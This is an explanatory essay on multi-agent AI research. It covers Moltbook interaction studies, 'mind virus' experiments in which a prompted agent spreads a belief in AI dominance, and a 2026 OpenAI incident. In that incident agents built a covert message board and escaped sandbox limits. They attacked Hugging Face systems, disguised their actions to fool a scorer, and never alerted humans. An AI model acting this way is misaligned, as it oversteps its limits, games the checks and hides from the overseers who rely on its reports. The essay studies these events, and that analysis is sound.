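Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads that had comments, no comment ever got a reply. In 91.4%, the agent that wrote the post never commented. Only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. A program trained to recognise arguments classified about 65% of comments as neither supporting, disputing nor rephrasing what they were answering.

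De Marzo and colleagues found somewhat more conversation in large threads. Among those with at least 25 comments, only 13.2% were flat, and the longest chain of replies was typically three deep. However, larger threads were wider without being much deeper. Some of the site's statistics resembled those of human platforms. For example, the rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter. This similarity is weak evidence of social life, because a feed that favours recent posts could produce much the same pattern whoever was reading it.

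*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two interpretations of such findings. The agents may have been producing a shallow imitation of social media, or their social behaviour may take forms very different from human conversation. Reply counts can't show which is right, since an agent could learn from a post without answering it. A more useful test is whether reading a post changed what the agent did later.

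### Did agents change one another?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tested this by turning each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Whenever an agent commented on a post, the study compared the agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. The result was much the same for posts picked at random from the same day. A version of the test based on word sequences also showed no effect.

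Votes had no measurable effect either. The study split each agent's history into blocks of ten posts and checked whether the next block moved towards the highest-scoring posts and away from the lowest-scoring ones. It didn't, and shuffling the scores made almost no difference. These are good tests of broad influence, but an average over so many comments could hide a few posts that changed many readers. The tests might also miss an agent that learned one useful command but kept writing about the same subjects.

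A forum's posts can grow more alike even if no agent changes. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 forums over 100 days, with 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight. Agents that stayed for at least ten weeks did not converge, even in forums where posts became more alike. Newcomers' first posts already resembled their chosen forum more than a randomly picked one, with average similarities of 0.47 and 0.34. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

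The team concludes that agents sorted themselves into suitable forums, but the agents may instead have adapted as soon as they arrived. A model posting in a cybersecurity forum will write about cybersecurity, whatever it wrote about before, so a better test would use the newcomer's earlier posts elsewhere. Differences in how long agents stayed could change a forum's character, but without reproduction this is only part of natural selection.

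Agents also had a common source of instructions in Moltbook's files. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to these files and compared agents' behaviour before and after each. When the site limited what new agents could do, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After it banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest forum, such posts fell there by 83%. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. Other things were changing at the same time, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but when thousands of agents change together, the server's instructions are the first explanation to check.

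This evidence suggests that Moltbook's agents mostly posted without interacting much. Agents did respond to text they were shown, but a post could usually affect an agent weeks later only if it was saved in a file that the agent would read again.

### Persona texts and "mind viruses"

A 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong described persona texts that users and chatbots copy from one conversation to another, and called them parasitic. These texts tell a chatbot who it is and how to speak. A user who likes a persona can have the chatbot write it down, then paste the text into a new conversation or publish it for others to try.

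Published examples can show that such texts exist and resemble one another, but not how often a text fails to spread, because they leave out the personas that nobody copied. Resemblance also doesn't prove that users copied from one another. Many users may have asked for the same kind of character, or the model may produce it readily without being asked.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested how ideas and goals spread between agents in the laboratory. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In one set of experiments, six agents shared a coding project. One agent's system prompt told it to spread a belief, such as a deep concern for whales or the view that AI should dominate humans. At first, this agent could only send direct messages. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's memory file and counted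 the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the belief.

The belief about AI dominance spread this way among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs spread more easily. In one run, agents began a project to preserve the sounds of whales. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

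In the main version, the first agent could message all the others, so a belief could reach everyone without a second agent passing it on. In a stricter test of self-spreading text, the first agent could reach only one colleague, who could reach the rest, and the belief seldom got past that colleague. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report that text spread along chains of agents that met briefly and lost their working context between meetings. The text survived in the agents' files.

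The starting prompts for the coding experiments came from artificial selection for spreading. A model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a pool of prompts over several generations, and the prompts that spread best supplied the next round. The resulting prompts shared what Papadopoulos and colleagues call a "viral persona", with language about consciousness, persistence, mirrors and resonance, largely regardless of the belief being spread. That language may help a text to spread, or Kimi may tend to write it when asked for a spreadable belief. A control in which Kimi rewrote randomly chosen prompts could distinguish these explanations.

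### Does selection explain what spread?

In both cases, the text is what might evolve, and it can certainly have heredity. A pasted persona is an exact copy, and an earlier analysis cited by Li found that about a third of Moltbook's messages duplicated viral templates. A persona that a chatbot rewrites from memory is a looser copy. Edits introduce variation. Some texts leave more copies than others, but it is much harder to show that their content is the reason.

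Much of the repetition on Moltbook came from people running fast scripts. Automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens made up 64.1% of the posts in the largest forum. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's sample, nearly all of them on one day.

| What drives the spread | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| People | A user pastes a persona into a new chat | Count only the copies made without an instruction from a person |
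| The site's instructions | Posts about "my human" | Give half the agents different wording |
| A ranking algorithm | A post near the top of the feed gets more readers | Show posts in random order |
| Agents | An agent writes a message into its memory and sends it on | Count how often agents copy each version they read |

Ranking may have had little to do with quality. Li and colleagues found that posts closer to a forum's average meaning got higher scores, but a post 0.1 closer scored only about 3% higher. Even a small advantage could build up if higher-scoring posts were read and copied more, though nobody has shown that they were copied more.

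If users keep the personas they enjoy and drop the rest, they are doing what Darwin called unconscious selection, which could make personas more flattering or dramatic. Calling a persona parasitic also implies that it spreads at its users' expense, which requires separate evidence that they are worse off.

To measure cultural selection, researchers would need a record of which text each copy came from and how many agents or people had read each version. Suppose version A has 10,000 readers and 50 of them copy it, while version B has 1,000 readers and 20 copy it. A leaves more copies, but B's readers are four times as likely to pass it on. Whether B keeps spreading also depends on how many readers each copy reaches. If each reaches 30, it produces an average of 0.6 new copies and the text dies out. If each reaches 100, it produces two and the text spreads. A change in the feed can therefore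 make a text spread even if its wording stays the same.

Researchers would have to assign versions of a text to readers at random, so that a popular author or a good position in the feed didn't skew the result. They would also need a neutral control. If one version still did better, they could edit the passage they thought responsible and see whether the advantage disappeared.

Moltbook's public archive can't support this analysis because it records posts, authors, times and votes, but not the agents' system prompts or what each agent had read before it wrote. Owners could log both on their own machines, and logs from a few hundred volunteers might be enough for a first test.

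## The agent collectives inside OpenAI in 2026

People connected their agents to Moltbook so that the agents could talk. At OpenAI, agents that the company had meant to keep apart set up their own message board. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also bypassed the restrictions on their test environment and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

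Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, which a longer technical report covers in detail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

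### Why the agents began to talk

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give enough access. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198.

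About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents had enough computing budget to run for days. One agent, later known as PHASEONE10841, concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that agents in other sandboxes were using the same internal software service, and it left a short message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this message board. Other agents had set up a board about five hours before this one, but it never became as popular.

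Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut that gave the right flag for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days on joint projects to fool that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the shortcut alone would have worked.

### Delegation, succession and rules

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent the new agent a file of notes, reasoning that it "can take over research". This successor then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable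 to the successor. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 50%.

Other agents, not the successor, coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The successor seems to have lost interest after finding nothing there that would help its own projects.

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and machines. A shared resource often had an "owner". An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, or VETO to block a plan. In one case, a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to make changes. It looked at how a teammate had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. A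 second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it.

The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's work was blocking a shared queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. Agents complained about such behaviour and pressed each other to keep promises, but neither account describes a regular penalty for breaking a rule. The closest thing to enforcement came when some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

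An agent can talk about owners and vetoes without anyone acting on them, just as an agent in a simulated town can claim to be a farmer without growing food. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says that the investigators could not at first tell how much of this language was functional and how much was "weird play-acting". They became convinced that much of it was functional after more transcripts let them follow projects from the first proposal to the result.

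### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help only other agents. In one project, agents tried to gather information about the scorer after submitting their answers. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so the agent would never see what it discovered, and a mistake could make it fail its task. The successor assigned agents to recruit volunteers, usually from among agents with little budget left.

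One recruit, which still had a very large budget, hesitated to give up its own chance. It agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its "own utility" might already be near zero. Another agent promised to take part in a risky test, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently did. In an earlier test, an agent tried something that might crash its own sandbox and never reported back. Others then posted warnings against repeating the experiment.

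It is unclear how much these agents were sacrificing. Many had already seen the flag through the shortcut and believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did next. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer withdrew from a more dangerous version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its own task too great. This suggests it was weighing its own score against the benefit to the group.

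Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour of recruitment. The categories could overlap. Ninety-seven agents showed an interest in information about the scorer, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. A shared obstacle may therefore explain much of the cooperation, but not all of it, since agents often gave help that did nothing for their own tasks.

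Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left without joining in. But an automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### How far the record can be trusted

The independent investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data it used came from 7 July or later. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the earlier board that agents built during training and about what other agents did after 13 July.

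OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which is very important for explaining why the agents cooperated. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the model's reasoning, so many of the other "quotations" are paraphrases.

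The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that its analysis may have made the agents look more impressive or better coordinated than they were. They didn't catch it lying, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

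People can also see organisation that isn't there. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some collective project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. By then, their transcripts covered more than 90% of the activity on the board, up from roughly 30% on the second visit.

Some of the records are false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents disguised their actions to test ways of fooling the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious examples, but they could have missed subtler ones.

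Words such as "sacrifice" and "collective" in the agents' stated reasoning are weak evidence of what caused the agents to act. Newport points to research showing that models sometimes give plausible reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer. He also argues that a model told it is an AI system may imitate the science fiction in its training data.

The agents' actions are better evidence. They ran code that others had posted, waited when told to wait, and in some cases ended their own runs in tests that could help only others. Their stated belief about the scorer would also explain why they kept working for days after they had the right flags. One could test that explanation by telling similar agents clearly that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents submitted their answers immediately, the belief probably caused the original delay.

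### From one board to the next

The first board began during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking whether anyone had it, and other agents began to find such notes the next day. By 4 July, the agents were so active that the service they were using broke down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. The leaders of the response did not yet realise that agents had been using the service to communicate. When testing resumed, agents created the board described above.

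Early on 12 July, many of the board's users stopped running at the same moment, including the agents coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity on the board fell sharply but did not stop. The next day, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some of the remaining agents started signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. Nineteen agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. The investigators noticed that a later group of agents found the board and adopted the same scheme, but didn't study that group because it fell outside the agreed dates.

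On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI reports that the new agents reused it to regain access that their predecessors once had. Cotra guesses that they also took ideas from the earlier agents' messages.

Patel's story on the Dwarkesh Podcast presents these events as three successive civilisations, each arising from the remains of the one before, but the second and third inherited different things. The agents of July could not read the messages of May and June because OpenAI had erased them. They ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and anything the model had learned about using such a board was in its weights. The agents of 19 July ran on another model, so they inherited files and notes instead.

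The first connection depended on OpenAI training a model and then testing it. The second required only that some files survived and that later agents could read them. Deleting the files would have broken only the second connection, as the rebuilt board had already shown.

### Was it a civilisation?

Patel defends the word by saying he would use it for an alien species that behaved the same way. He points to the secret channel, the hierarchy, the rules for coordination and the agents that gave up their own chances for a shared aim. The OpenAI researcher known as roon also defends it. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, calls it an exaggeration. Newport rejects it more completely, because he sees only prompts sent in a loop.

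The five criteria for a civilisation set out earlier give a more definite answer than the word itself.

| Criterion | Evidence from the July board | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Agents worked on different parts of joint projects and used one another's results | Specialists who kept their roles for more than a few days |
| Enforced norms | Agents usually respected HOLD and VETO | Regular penalties for breaking the rules |
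| Institutions that outlast their members | The founder handed over its work, and later agents adopted the signing scheme | A coordinating body that kept working after the losses of 12 July |
| Accumulating knowledge | Agents improved shared techniques over several days | A comparison with one agent given the same total computing time |
| Control over resources | Agents managed shared machines, some of which they had taken over | Control over the computing power that kept them running |

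On OpenAI's board, one agent's experiment often depended on code from a second agent and advice from several more. This is much stronger evidence for division of labour than there was in Project Sid, where agents chose different jobs but nobody tested whether they needed one another's work.

The evidence on knowledge is promising but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but this is an informed judgement rather than an experimental result. A group of 1,200 agents also gets 1,200 runs' worth of computing, so some of its success would be expected even if the agents had never communicated. Researchers could estimate how much communication helped by running the same number of agents with and without a board, in a sealed environment and on a harmless task.

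The group is weakest on lasting institutions and control over resources. The board described in the investigation lasted less than a week within the period covered, and much of the group disappeared when its runs ended. An agent could persuade others to help it but could not give itself more computing time.

These facts fit Miles's position best. The July group was more than a crowd and had some features of a society, but it was far short of a civilisation. The agents' own term, "collective", describes it without implying a full society or a civilisation. The group might be better compared to a large improvised work crew whose members had different jobs but faced the same obstacle.

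Newport's description of a single agent is accurate, but it isn't enough to determine what a group of agents does. This group consisted of many hundreds of independent loops, as he acknowledged in his correction of 1 September, rather than a few agents with their own helpers. Newport also noted that commenters thought communication among them "somewhat expected", since OpenAI had reportedly tuned the model to cooperate. That is a good reason not to treat the board as a society that formed spontaneously, but the division of labour is still real, just as people's cooperation is real when they have been trained to cooperate.

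Patel says he is less concerned with the vocabulary than with whether more capable models, under similar pressure to cheat, could interfere with how their successors are trained. Such interference would be dangerous whether or not anyone called the group a civilisation, and it would also bring the case closer to evolution.

### Was it evolution?

The agents could have evolved on the board only if some left more copies than others because of inherited differences. Neither account shows this. OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, which models they used and how long they could run. New agents arrived on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI had started more batches, and there is no sign that it based them on the agents that had done best. Even the successor was a separate attempt at the same task that inherited a file of notes, rather than a copy that the founder had made.

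Agents that copied their own weights and started new runs would be a different matter. Patel wrote that the public evidence didn't rule out that the agents had copied their weights out of OpenAI, though he doubted they had. Roon replied that the machines the agents took over had no access to the weights, and Patel added this reply to his essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

#### What training rewarded

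OpenAI attributes the agents' readiness to communicate to their training. The company had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes this behaviour generalised, so that agents without the tool began to improvise other channels. When they did this during reinforcement learning, training reinforced the behaviour.

In one training run that had contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. A reward for finishing tasks could produce this pattern if idle notes made no difference to the score and useful exchanges raised it. That would be optimisation on a fixed objective that gave too little weight to how agents reached their results.

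The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. It comes from a single run, which OpenAI examined with a monitor it had improved after learning what to look for. A rise during training also doesn't show that the collaboration tool was the original cause. To test that, OpenAI could train two models that differ only in whether their training includes multi-agent tasks, then compare how often their agents try to communicate when told to work alone.

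There may also have been a feedback loop. Agents in training left notes that changed the environment for other agents in training, and any reward those agents earned by using the notes then changed the model. This resembles what biologists call niche construction. But training adjusted the weights of one network, and there was no population of networks competing to leave descendants.

For whole models, as opposed to agents, success on the board led to fewer descendants. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. This supports Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication, in which breeders remove dangerous animals. But this kind of selection can fail if the breeder doesn't notice the danger. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to an improvised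 board, but staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

#### Which techniques spread

The notes and techniques are better candidates for evolution than the agents. Agents could copy a file exactly or improve it, and some versions spread much further than others.

The clearest example is a technique for disguising an agent's actions. At least three agents appear to have made versions of it work on 9 July, but those versions were not widely used. Later that day, another agent posted a version with reusable code. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had used the technique successfully. Others extended it, and over the next two days agents replaced it with more powerful versions.

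Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier versions may have failed to spread further because their inventors hadn't packaged or advertised them as well. One inventor's run ended about 22 seconds after its success, before it could tell anyone. If packaging was the reason, a trait of the posted file affected how often it was copied, which is what selection requires. But the order of events is uncertain, because the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. Their estimates were usually accurate to within a minute but could occasionally be wrong by hours.

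The history of mailboxes shows why similarity alone is poor evidence of copying. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. Several hours later, another agent looked at a mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a "new convention" and made its own. By 13 July, mailboxes held about 19,500 messages. The transcripts show that at least two agents probably invented the idea separately, which is not surprising because most of the agents ran on the same model. Without the transcripts, the folders might have suggested that every mailbox descended from the first.

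All this is strong evidence of cultural transmission, and it makes cultural selection plausible. But the agents improved techniques deliberately, so much of the progress came from how they rewrote them rather than from which versions they copied, though nobody has measured the two effects separately.

The transcripts could support a better test than Moltbook's archive, because they often show what an agent had read before it acted. The investigators built a database that matched messages to their writers and readers. A researcher could use such a database to measure what fraction of readers adopted each version of a technique. But this one includes only the messages that GPT-5.6 Sol rated most important in each stretch of a transcript. Messages that agents read and ignored would often be missing, which would make any technique's success rate look too high. Even a count that included every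 message would need a neutral control, such as a run in which agents saw randomly chosen versions.

### The team that solved Navier–Stokes

In September, OpenAI deliberately put a much larger group of about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time.

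People chose the agents' goal. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. The researchers set a new internal model to work on the remaining problems, and the work on this problem cost millions of dollars. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

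According to Lo and Zhao, the agents tried different formulations of the problem, shared their intermediate findings and built on the promising ones. The agents reached a solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 more writing it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verifying it. Lo and Zhao say the search "resembles evolution" because it generated variants, kept the promising ones and passed useful information to later attempts.

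The resemblance to evolution is in the ideas rather than the agents. The team kept partial results, and an agent whose approach failed could take up another agent's. The target also stayed the same, whatever the other agents were doing. This makes the process more like AlphaEvolve's search for better programs than like natural selection. But AlphaEvolve can score every program, whereas it may be hard to tell whether a partial proof can be completed.

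In both groups, agents divided up a problem that was too hard for one of them and built on results that others had shared. The September team had permission to do this, and its work ended with a proof checker that would have rejected a faulty argument however many agents believed it. The July group, by contrast, spent days preparing for an imaginary check.

Few people would call the September team a civilisation, since it was 10,000 agents working for a few days on a problem that somebody else had set, although its size and coordination give it a better claim than the July group. To find out whether selection among ideas contributed much to the proof, one would need a record of which partial results led to which, including the abandoned ones, and of how agents decided which to pursue. A comparison run could give each agent a random sample of the others' findings. If that run did nearly as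 well, sharing findings would have mattered more than choosing among them.
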